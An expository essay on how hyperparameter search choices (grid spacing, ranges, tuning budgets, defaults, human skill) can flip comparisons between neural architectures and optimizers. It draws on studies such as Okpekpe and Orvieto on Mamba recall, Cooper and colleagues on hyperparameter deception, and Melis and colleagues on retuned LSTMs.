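Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, found a real case of a missed window. In their main task, which tests memory, a network reads a list of paired symbols and then must give the partners of several of them. After reading "K 3 P 8 T 5", for example, it should answer 8 when it sees P again. The pairs change randomly between samples and come from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, so the network can't memorize them. The sequences were 64 to 512 symbols long and held 4 to 64 pairs.

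A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to look back at every earlier symbol. Recurrent models read the sequence in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so they need less computation on long inputs but have to compress what they have read. Mamba is a well-known recent example. Okpekpe and Orvieto also count Hyena, which is built on long convolutions, as a recurrent model.

Earlier results on this task seemed to favor attention over designs that need less compute. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks and found that attention solved the task at every sequence length with a width of 64. Hyena and similar models got above 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. For each architecture, Arora and colleagues tried four learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and reported the best test accuracy. If the four were evenly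 spaced, they were two-thirds of a decade apart, and a window of learning rates 0.3 decades wide would fall between them 55% of the time.

Okpekpe and Orvieto ran the original code with the original learning rates, then repeated the experiment on a finer grid. They used six widths from 64 to 2,048 and three seeds, and the study took over 3,000 runs and about 20,000 GPU-hours. Attention did well across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates but reached near-perfect accuracy at a few, which the earlier grid could miss. With the finer grid, the recurrent models generally improved, and Mamba solved the task at widths far below the sequence length.

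The finer grid undermined the broader conclusion that recurrent models need a width close to the sequence length. It didn't overturn a Mamba score from the *Zoology* paper, because that paper didn't include Mamba, although a later blog post described some experiments with it.

The extra attempts in a finer grid can't plausibly explain why Mamba's average over three seeds rose from near zero to near 100%, because they would raise it by only a few standard deviations of run-to-run noise.

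Even with better tuning, Hyena still fell well short of the transformers at small widths. In single-layer tests on sequences of 256 symbols, the smallest Mamba that solved the task had width 64, while Hyena needed 1,024. The earlier conclusion about width therefore seems roughly right for Hyena and wrong for Mamba, and the four-point grid couldn't distinguish the two cases.

### Width helps one family and depth the other

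The range of model sizes matters as well as the range of learning rates. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that single-layer recurrent models improved steadily with width, and a well-tuned single-layer Mamba reached 99%. A single-layer transformer got about 2%, and widening it to 2,048 didn't help. With two layers, even the narrowest transformer solved the hardest version of the task, and adding more layers brought no further improvement.

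A researcher who swept only width at depth 1 would conclude that Mamba is far better at recall. One who swept only depth at a small width might well conclude the opposite, particularly with a coarse set of learning rates. Okpekpe and Orvieto saw a similar pattern on a second task, in which the network has to copy out a whole string:

| Architecture | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
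|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

Of the two Mamba networks with as many parameters as the transformer, one matches its accuracy and the other mostly fails. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that researchers should scale recurrent models in width and transformers in depth. However, the table doesn't list the learning rate for each row, and Mamba worked only in a narrow range of learning rates on this task too. Some of the failure at 24 layers could again be due to the grid missing that range.

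### Window widths don't transfer between studies

Later work suggests that it is risky to choose the grid's step size by looking up how narrow an architecture's learning-rate window is. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, ran their own learning-rate sweep on associative recall because they expected Mamba to be sensitive. To their surprise, purely recurrent networks performed well across a broad range of learning rates. Hybrids, which combine many recurrent layers with a few transformer layers, had the narrow windows. The ranking of the architectures stayed mostly the same for any learning rate between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

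The window's width evidently depends on details of the code, the network and the task, as well as on the architecture. It is therefore safer to set the step by measuring the window directly, with one dense sweep of each architecture at a small size. If the polynomial network trains well across a range of 0.3 decades in that sweep, a step of 0.15 decades puts two points in the window and leaves some room for it to shrink in deeper networks.

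A finer search doesn't always change the winner. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* compares Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, with another recurrent design, using five seeds at each of three learning rates. The results in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) were:

| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.867 | 0.955 | 0.606 |
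| Rival design | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.330 |

At the shared default learning rate of 0.001, the rival leads Mamba-2 by 0.10. When each design uses its best rate, the lead shrinks to 0.045, so more than half of the original gap came from the default. A comparison run only at 0.01 would have shown Mamba-2 clearly ahead, because at that rate the rival's training collapses on four of five seeds and Mamba-2's on two.

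### Two reasonable searches, opposite conclusions

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) named the general problem "hyperparameter deception" in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. (This is a different Cooper from the one in the hybrid study.) Their two worked examples compare optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight corrections, but the problem is not specific to optimizers.

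Cooper and colleagues' first example repeats a much-cited 2017 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which trains VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The experiment compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Heavy Ball, which adds momentum by averaging recent corrections, and Adam, which also rescales the correction for each weight. Wilson and colleagues varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Repeating that search, Cooper and colleagues also found that SGD and Heavy Ball beat Adam. When they then tuned Adam's epsilon setting as well, the difference essentially disappeared.

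Adam's rule shows why. Write *m* for the averaged correction, *v* for a running average of its squared size and α for the learning rate:

$$\text{step} = \alpha \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Adam's epsilon prevents division by zero and is usually set to 10⁻⁸. If it is much larger than √*v*, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, and the step is close to (α/ε)*m*, which is Heavy Ball's step up to a constant factor. So Adam should do at least about as well as Heavy Ball when the learning rate is suitable and epsilon is large enough. Adam lost the first comparison because the search didn't include those settings.

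The objection that Adam with an epsilon of 10¹¹ is Adam in name only seems mathematically right to me, but it narrows the original claim more than it defends it.

The results still support the claim that Adam with epsilon near its default does worse than SGD on this task, but not the broader claim that adaptive methods do worse than non-adaptive ones. Cooper and colleagues note that limiting the claim to small values of epsilon might have avoided the problem.

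Their second example changes only the spacing. They trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network, to predict text from Wikipedia, using either Heavy Ball or a variant of momentum called Nesterov. One grid had nine learning rates (1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40) and the other had four (10, 20, 30 and 40). They repeated each combination ten times. Nesterov performed better on the nine-point grid, but Heavy Ball performed better on the four-point grid.

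The larger grid contains every value in the smaller one, plus five more. Unless noise produced the switch, Nesterov's best learning rate must be one of those five. A researcher could easily justify either grid, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

Repeating the runs doesn't help here, because a difference can be statistically significant on both grids and point in opposite directions.

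### What it means for a search to be safe from deception

Cooper and colleagues wanted a definition that covers honest accidents as well as cheating, so they imagined the worst case. An opponent picks the ranges, the spacing and the seeds, runs as many searches as time allows, and deletes any results that don't suit. The opponent can't control the random numbers that a seed produces. The definition uses three symbols:

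- *p* is a claim, such as "the polynomial network beats the perceptron", and ¬*p* is its denial.
- *Bp* means that a reader of the results concludes *p*.
- ◇ₜ*p* means that the opponent has a strategy that is certain to bring *p* about in an expected time of at most *t*.

A procedure is *t*-non-deceptive if, for every claim *p*,

$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t B p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t B \neg p)$$

If somebody with a budget of *t* could lead the reader to conclude ¬*p*, then nobody with the same budget can lead the reader to conclude *p* at will. This requirement ensures consistency but doesn't guarantee truth. A reader who always concludes that the perceptron wins meets it, and so does one who never concludes anything.

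The simplest defence is to accept *p* only if the results support it and no search within the budget could have supported ¬*p*. That satisfies the definition almost by construction, but checking it would mean knowing the outcome of every affordable search. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a practical procedure based on random search, which draws configurations at random from a chosen distribution instead of taking them from a grid:

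1. Run *K* × *R* random trials.
2. Split them into *R* groups of *K* trials.
3. Draw a conclusion from each group separately, as an ordinary researcher would.
4. Accept a conclusion only if all *R* groups agree on it.

An opponent now needs *R* groups to come out the same way together. If one group supports *p* with probability *Q*, all of them do so with probability *Q*ᴿ, and the expected cost of waiting for that is *KR*/*Q*ᴿ trials. The theorem gives the number of groups that makes this too expensive for at least one of the two conclusions:

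$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

Here γ limits how much the allowed search distributions can differ. For any set of configurations, no allowed distribution may give it more than *e*^γ times the probability that another allowed distribution gives it. (One step of the published proof uses an inequality the wrong way round, since 1/(1 + *x*) is never smaller than *e*⁻ˣ. Replacing *e*⁻ˣ with 2⁻ˣ repairs the step and leads to the same *R*.)

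The number of groups grows only with the square root of *t*, so an honest researcher can guard against an opponent with a much larger budget. But it also grows exponentially with γ. With *K* = 10, an opponent's budget of 10,000 trials and γ = 0.1, the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. If the allowed distributions can differ by a factor of two (γ ≈ 0.69), the researcher needs 1,012 groups, or 10,120 trials, which is more than the opponent has.

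The assumption also excludes most real disagreements about ranges. Suppose one researcher samples learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and another from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. Only the second gives any probability to rates above 10⁻², so no finite γ satisfies the assumption for both. The theorem protects against disagreement over how heavily to sample different parts of an agreed range. It would not have settled the dispute over epsilon, which was about whether to search there at all.

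### The defence in practice

Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version on the VGG16 example. They first chose a range for epsilon with a coarse search and then ran 200 random trials for each optimizer. From these they drew 11 comparisons at random, took the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. They accepted a verdict only if the share of the 10,000 majorities supporting it reached a threshold:

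| Comparison | Share saying the rival beats Adam | Share saying it doesn't | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 0.213 | 0.788 | Doesn't beat Adam | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Heavy Ball and Adam | 0.168 | 0.832 | Doesn't beat Adam | Doesn't beat Adam | No conclusion |

A reader who sets a stricter threshold reaches no conclusion, which is sensible when the optimizers perform so similarly. But the thresholds are less objective than they look, because the share also depends on how many comparisons each majority is taken over, and someone has to choose and defend that number. If the 11 comparisons are treated as independent draws, a share of 0.788 means that Adam did at least as well as SGD in about 62% of individual comparisons. If each majority were taken over 101 comparisons instead, the same 62% would produce a share of about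 99% and pass every threshold in the table.

The procedure also compares typical trials, while most architecture papers compare the best ones. Many of Heavy Ball's random trials collapsed to 10% accuracy, which is what random guessing among ten classes would give, although its good trials reached about 92%. Comparing single trials counts those collapses against Heavy Ball. That is useful to somebody who can run only a few trials, but it doesn't show which optimizer is better after careful tuning.

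### Working checks for a range

Researchers can start by spacing learning rates and weight decay values by equal ratios. The nine-point LSTM grid used roughly equal differences, which left a gap of 0.7 decades between 1 and 5 but only 0.06 between 35 and 40. Equal ratios also suit widths (64, 128, 256), while depth and degree are small whole numbers and can increase by one or two at a time.

The next check is whether the best value lies at the edge of the range. If it does, the scores may still be rising there, and the researcher should extend the range until they clearly fall. Cooper and colleagues recommend searching far enough to include values at which performance gets worse. Here is the check on the invented comparison, with a perceptron of width 128 and a polynomial network of width 64, which have equal numbers of parameters. The scores are validation accuracies in percent:

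| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 86.9 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| Polynomial network | 90.8 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 84.5 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The original learning rate range stopped at 0.01, and within it the polynomial network led the perceptron 92.0 to 91.7. But the perceptron's best score was at the upper edge. Adding two higher learning rates put the perceptron ahead, 92.2 to 92.0.

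Both best values now lie inside the range, so the researcher can refine around them by testing the geometric midpoints between each best value and its neighbours. These are 0.00017 and 0.00055 for the polynomial network, and 0.017 and 0.055 for the perceptron. Suppose the polynomial network reaches 92.4 at 0.00017 and the perceptron doesn't improve. The ranking then reverses again and the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, which may be no more than the variation between seeds. Refining only the favourite would have hidden how unstable the ranking is.

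A search over two values can never pass the edge check, because the better one is always at an edge. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) compares a recurrent model that has a matrix-shaped memory against other models, including a transformer. The transformer search covered three sizes and two training lengths, but only two learning rates, 0.0003 and 0.001. None of its 33 runs passed the threshold for recall. These failures are decent evidence about those two rates, but only weak evidence that the transformer would also fail at 0.0001 or 0.003.

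For width and depth, the check often can't be completed, because networks may keep improving up to the largest size the researcher can train. An honest claim then states the limit, such as "up to width 256". Degree can't go below 1, so the grid doesn't need extending if the best value is 1.

The edge check and refinement won't find a window like Mamba's. When nearly every score is close to zero, there is no slope to follow towards the good region, and refining around the highest-scoring point may lead away from it. Only a small enough grid step helps, so the dense sweep at a size that takes little compute should come first.

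Cooper and colleagues began their search for epsilon with every power of ten from 10⁻¹² to 10¹². They ran each value once and repeatedly trimmed the range towards the best scores, ending with 10¹⁰ to 10¹² and a best value of 10¹¹. Because a large epsilon shrinks every step, they also had to raise the learning rate with it, so they searched over the ratio of the two. If they had kept the learning rate in its usual range, the large values of epsilon would have looked useless.

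The researcher should make all these adjustments using validation scores and fix the final range before looking at the test set. Otherwise, they may be tempted to extend the range when their favourite is losing and stop when it is winning. Cooper and colleagues chose settings by test accuracy in the VGG16 example, which is enough to show that a conclusion can flip but would be a poor way to establish a winner. Writing down a rule in advance, such as "extend by one decade until both architectures have their best score at least two grid points from the edge", removes most of the temptation. Registering the plan publicly lets others check that the researcher followed it.

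### Can the range always be questioned?

No finite sweep covers every possible setting, so a critic can always say that the perceptron would have won at some setting outside the grid. Accepting this objection would make every comparison worthless.

Cooper and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to defend against an opponent with unlimited computing time, since no real researcher has it, so they set a limit, *t*. The claim then becomes that no reasonable search taking less than *t* would have led to the opposite conclusion. This is weaker than claiming that the polynomial network is better, but it is possible to support. Anyone who thinks *t* is too small can repeat the work with a larger one.

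The reply works against critics who demand endless computing, but less well against a critic who suggests a new setting that takes little computing to test. A budget limits how many trials researchers run, not which settings they think of. Tuning epsilon took no extraordinary amount of computing; the earlier search had just treated it as a constant. Cooper and colleagues accept that the research community ultimately decides what range is reasonable, and they ask researchers to explain how they chose theirs.

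Explaining the range at least lets critics test the objection. If the researcher reports that the perceptron did best at a learning rate of 0.03 and worse on both sides, a critic who suspects the learning rate has to explain why a second peak is likely. A critic who suspects a fixed setting, such as the optimizer, can change it and train a few perceptrons. If one of them beats the polynomial network's best score, someone has to train the polynomial network with the same change before anyone can say which architecture performs better.

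## Giving each architecture an equal chance to be tuned

After choosing the ranges, a researcher still has to decide how much to tune each architecture. "The same tuning budget" can mean the same number of trials, the same amount of computing or the same amount of human care. These three rules conflict in the invented comparison.

### Equal trials, equal compute and equal care

Suppose the researcher trains the perceptron at five depths, five widths and four learning rates, for 100 configurations, and the polynomial network on the same grid at each of four degrees, for 400. The larger grid favors the polynomial network, even though every setting the two architectures share has the same list of values. If both architectures' scores come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best-of-k calculation puts the perceptron's best score at 2.51 s above the mean and the polynomial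 network's at 2.97 s. The polynomial network should lead by about 0.46 s without being any better, and it has a 400 in 500 chance of coming first.

Giving each architecture equal compute has the opposite effect. In the earlier invented timings, a polynomial network took three times as long to train as a perceptron of the same width. If that ratio holds across the grid, the compute needed to train 100 perceptrons would train only 33 polynomial networks.

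| Rule (invented example) | Perceptron trials | Polynomial trials | Expected lead if neither is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grid, every degree | 100 | 400 | Polynomial network, 0.46 s |
| Equal trials | 100 | 100 | None |
| Equal compute | 100 | 33 | Perceptron, 0.43 s |

Like the earlier best-of-k figures, these assume independent trials and the same spread of scores for both architectures.

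Neither count measures how carefully the learning rates were chosen. In the learning-rate table from the invented comparison, both architectures could have had four trials each, at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The perceptron would then have reached 91.7% and the polynomial network 91.1%, with two of the polynomial network's four trials failing. Four rates chosen around the region where each architecture trains well give 92.2% and 92.0%. The number of trials is the same, but the perceptron's lead shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2 because someone found out where the polynomial network trains well.

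### Two remedies for the extra setting

The simplest repair is to cut the larger sweep down to size. The researcher draws 100 of the polynomial network's 400 scores at random, notes the best, and averages over many such draws. There is also an exact formula. Sort the N scores from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, x_N. The best of k randomly chosen scores is xᵢ when the draw includes xᵢ and takes its other k − 1 members from the i − 1 scores below it, so

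$$E[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{i=k}^{N} x_i \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With k = 100 and N = 400, the best configuration overall appears in only a quarter of the draws, so a polynomial network whose lead comes from one exceptional configuration will lose much of that lead.

Subsampling has its own bias, against designs with many settings. If only one of the four degrees works well, about 25 of the 100 sampled trials use it, and the best of those 25 averages 1.97 s, compared with 2.51 s for the best of the perceptron's 100. The researcher can avoid this bias by fixing one degree before seeing any scores and comparing 100 trials with 100, but the claim then covers only that degree. Choosing the degree after seeing the scores restores the original advantage.

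The second remedy is to compare the architectures at every budget, from one trial up to the size of the smaller sweep. If the polynomial network leads throughout that range, the choice of budget within it doesn't affect which architecture comes out ahead. If the lead changes, the researcher can report the budgets at which it does.

### The language models that lost to an older design

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) is the best-known case of equal tuning reversing a ranking of architectures. It compared the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, with two newer designs with better published results at predicting text. These were the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design named after the automated method, neural architecture search, that had picked it from thousands of candidates.

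Melis and colleagues gave each network a fixed number of parameters, 10 million or 24 million, and tuned the other settings with Google Vizier, a program that selects each new configuration based on the scores of earlier ones. Vizier adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay, the share of parameters spent on representing input words, and several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its data). Even with so few settings, the searches took thousands of trials to converge.

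The scores below are test perplexities. A perplexity of 60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words, so lower is better. Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 are standard collections of text.

| Architecture | Earlier published score, Penn Treebank | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million | Retuned on Wikitext-2, 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 59.6 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
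| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first. With 10 million parameters, it beat the published score of 62.4 for a NAS network with 54 million. Melis and colleagues retrained their best configurations with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is robust, so most of the gaps in the table are too large to be due to chance.

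The LSTM did have an advantage of its own, though, because Melis and colleagues tried it at three depths and each rival at only one. At depth 1, the LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 59.5 on Penn Treebank, level with NAS at 59.7, so its win at that size depends on the extra depths. A single-layer LSTM also beats NAS at 10 million parameters and on Wikitext-2, so those wins don't depend on them. The LSTM beats the recurrent highway network by more than 2.5 points at every depth tried.

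Melis and colleagues accept that their set-up might favour LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly. That would explain why it gained only about 3 points while the LSTM gained over 10. Some of the LSTM's gain also came from changes to the model around it. On a third dataset, where Melis and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long as the inventors had, the two architectures tied.

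Retuning for each dataset mattered as much as retuning for each architecture. An LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned on Penn Treebank, and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2. Earlier papers had reused Penn Treebank settings on Wikitext-2.

In parallel work, Merity and colleagues reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank with another carefully tuned LSTM, which supports the result. The ranking is now mostly of historical interest because transformers have replaced LSTMs in most language modelling, but the problem of comparing new designs with poorly tuned old ones remains.

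### A baseline that its makers never meant as one

Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues retuned an architecture for physics simulation in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026). The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of simulations, released with example scores for four architectures. Its makers disclosed that they had trained these architectures with little or no tuning and a limit of 12 hours per run, but later papers used the scores as benchmarks to beat.

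Pincha and colleagues tried tens of configurations of one of the four, a compressed version of the Fourier neural operator, on each of 17 tasks under the same 12-hour limit. They beat the published scores for both the compressed and the ordinary version on 15 tasks. The error hardly changed on several 3D tasks, but it fell 22-fold on a simulation of sound waves in a maze and at least 75-fold on a simulation of mixing fluids. A new architecture could have cut the published error tenfold on either of those two simulations and still done worse than the old one with modest tuning.

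Pincha and colleagues also gave their networks only one past state of the simulation, where the originals had up to four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. They regard the smaller input as a handicap, which would make the gains more impressive. They trained each chosen configuration only once, so the smallest differences may be noise.

The retuned network also had a lower error than all four published baselines on at least ten tasks. This is no evidence that it is a better architecture than the U-Nets among them, because nobody had tuned the U-Nets. Pincha and colleagues say so and ask readers not to adopt their scores as new benchmarks.

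Their runs also show that networks given equal compute can get very different amounts of training. In the same 12 hours, some networks made 4 passes through their training data and others made 596. Seven of the 17 chosen networks were still improving when time ran out. When Pincha and colleagues repeated the search on the sound-wave task with a 36-hour limit, they chose a larger network with a lower learning rate, and its error was 4.7 times smaller. A time limit on each run therefore favours small networks that learn quickly. It would put the invented polynomial network, whose passes are slow, at a disadvantage before anyone compared accuracies.

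### What remains of a twofold speedup after equal tuning

Comparisons of optimizers isolate the effect of tuning more cleanly, because the architecture stays the same. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, against ten alternatives. Papers proposing such alternatives had typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, where a speedup of 2 means that AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss.

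Many of those papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the recipe's peak learning rate of 0.0006, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. Retuning one baseline setting can therefore produce as large a speedup as the largest usually claimed for a new optimizer. Copying AdamW's settings to other optimizers is also unfair, because the best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer with a similar update rule.

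Wen and colleagues tuned all eleven optimizers in three phases:

1. On six small set-ups, they used coordinate descent. This means changing one setting at a time while holding the others at their best values so far, keeping a change if it lowers the loss by more than 0.003, and going round again until nothing helps. For AdamW on 130 million parameters, a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch cut it to 3.263.
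2. They identified the settings whose best value changed with the size of the model or the amount of text, and retuned only those on six larger set-ups. AdamW had four such settings and Muon, one of the strongest rivals, had only the learning rate.
3. They fitted a formula that predicts the best value of each of these settings from the number of parameters and the amount of text, and used it for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

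This procedure tuned every optimizer with similar care by applying the same stopping rule, but it gave more trials to those with more settings. However, coordinate descent can miss good combinations of settings. Cooper and colleagues found that Adam with a very large epsilon works only if the learning rate rises with it. A search that changes one of the two at a time would reject both changes.

After this tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. The drop from 2 to 1.4 plausibly comes from a better-tuned baseline. One of the original papers, on the Soap optimizer, had tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. The further drop to 1.1 is a separate finding about model size, and other researchers dispute it.

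### Two disputes about the remaining speedup

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the advantage shrinks because the larger models are trained with the wrong settings. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they reduced the weight decay in proportion to width and adjusted the learning rate using μP, a set of rules meant to keep each layer's output changing by a similar amount per step at any width. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they left the settings unadjusted.

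Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a figure Qiu and colleagues take from earlier work, then

$$\frac{\text{relative change in compute}}{\text{relative change in loss}} \approx \frac{1}{0.05} = 20$$

and a setting that makes the loss 2% worse looks like a 40% difference in efficiency.

Wen and colleagues adjusted their settings, but they report checking the formula from the third phase with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula predicted slightly worse settings for Muon, the AdamW baseline was better tuned at 1.2 billion parameters, which would shrink Muon's measured lead. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay on larger models for all four of their optimizers and found no improvement. Their comparison is therefore better protected against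 uneven tuning, although they trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues used up to eight times as many.

A sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% for a modified version. So even if 1.1 is right for Muon as Wen and colleagues tuned it, optimizers of this kind can gain more.

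The other dispute is with Semenov and colleagues (2025), who found in a similar study that the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, and they suspect the main cause of the disagreement is batch size, the amount of text behind each correction. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 word pieces, while Wen and colleagues' used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy corrections, and Mars and AdEMAMix work partly by averaging out noise.

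The batch sizes in turn reflected the hardware. Wen and colleagues had 128 chips to keep busy, while Semenov and colleagues apparently had one to eight graphics processors. Semenov and colleagues used much bigger batches in their larger experiments, but with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen and colleagues searched for theirs and usually settled on 0.004 to 0.008. Each ranking could be right for its own batch size. Testing that would take one study that tunes every optimizer at both sizes.

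### How many trials are enough

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae et al., 2026) measures how results change as the number of trials grows. It compares ten methods that learn to control robots or play video games from recorded examples, on 114 datasets, with about 200 trials for most method-dataset pairs. It uses the full sweep as the reference and checks how many trials a smaller search needs to agree with it.

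In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. In Atari games, where the player picks from a short list of actions, the ranking was close to final within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

One likely reason the rankings were slow to settle is that the strongest methods often scored close together. A search can bring every method near its best score and still leave shortfalls larger than the gaps between methods. So 50 trials per method may be plenty to show how well a polynomial network can perform, but too few to rank it against a perceptron that scores almost the same.

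Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. They also found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of method-dataset pairs. Running a few configurations with many seeds would thus leave the larger source of uncertainty unexamined. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter more once the search has found good settings.

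### Whether being easy to tune is a merit

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) argue that a comparison should include tuning in its result, rather than try to remove its effect as the approaches so far have done. Most people who use a method can run only a few trials, and for them a method that works well at many settings may be better than one whose best result is higher but hard to find.

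The invented networks can illustrate this. Earlier, the perceptron trained well across 1.2 decades of learning rate and the polynomial network across only 0.3. If the researcher draws learning rates at random from a range of three decades, each trial hits the perceptron's window with probability 0.4 and the polynomial network's with probability 0.1. Say the perceptron scores 92.2% inside its window and 88% outside, and the polynomial network 92.4% and 85%. After k trials the expected best scores are 92.2 − 4.2 × 0.6ᵏ for the perceptron and 92.4 − 7.4 × 0.9ᵏ for the polynomial network:

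| Trials for each architecture | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 89.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Polynomial network | 85.7% | 88.0% | 91.9% | 92.4% |

The perceptron leads when each architecture gets up to 34 trials, and the polynomial network leads from 35 onwards, so giving both the same number of trials doesn't by itself settle which is better. A company about to train one network for years of use should look at the right-hand side of the table, while a student with only an afternoon should look at the left.

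Teja S and colleagues applied this reasoning to optimizers on nine tasks, using random search. On the classification tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave better average results than tuning all its settings for budgets of up to 16 trials. At large budgets the two were within 2–3% of each other. An extra setting can therefore hurt a design when there are few trials and help it when there are many. The same applies to the polynomial network's degree. Versions of plain gradient descent started about 20% behind the Adam runs that tuned only the learning rate, and were still about 10% behind at large budgets.

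They measured the budget in trials instead of hours, but found that their conclusions also held when they measured time. Their method for choosing search ranges is a weaker point. They first ran a broad search on the benchmark's tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and sampled from distributions fitted to those. They did not count that search toward the budget, on the grounds that others can reuse the ranges. That is reasonable for Adam, but nobody has such ranges for a new architecture, so its first users would have to run the search themselves.

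### The case for comparing defaults

If ease of tuning counts, the extreme case is to compare architectures at their default settings, with no tuning. This takes little computing and matches what many users do. It also gives the researcher no chance to favour one architecture during tuning.

Defaults vary in quality for reasons unrelated to the design, so a ranking by defaults may reflect how carefully someone chose them. Omi and colleagues tested six of their methods with the defaults of a popular software library. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the policy that produced the recorded examples, the average of the middle half of the scores was 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 after full tuning. In a separate comparison using settings recommended by the methods' inventors, one method overtook another after both were fully tuned.

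Better defaults help, but only for methods that researchers have already tuned on other datasets. Omi and colleagues set each hyperparameter to its median among the best tenth of trials on other datasets. This raised the score from 0.47 to 0.70, about half the gain from full tuning, with no search on the new dataset. A perceptron could have defaults like these, because people have trained perceptrons on thousands of datasets. The polynomial network's defaults would be whatever settings its inventor ended up with, probably after weeks of work on the dataset used in the comparison. A comparison using default settings is fair only if the researcher chooses both methods' defaults using other datasets.

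### The person doing the tuning

Human skill is the hardest part of the tuning budget to equalise. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same image-recognition network on the same data. Each person had two hours, an identical graphics processor and 15 settings to adjust. Anand and colleagues then retrained the network ten times with each person's final settings and measured its accuracy on test data.

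More experienced people got better results in fewer attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between months of experience and accuracy. Novices tended to guess and to change optional settings at once, while most of the others began from the suggested defaults. Even among the experts, who were all working on the same architecture, final accuracy differed by as much as 5%, more than the initial two-point lead in the invented comparison.

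The study is small, covers a single network and dataset, and counts anyone with more than nine months of experience as an expert. It shows a correlation, so something associated with experience, such as programming skill, could explain part of the result. Still, it is direct evidence that two competent people can get noticeably different scores from the same architecture.

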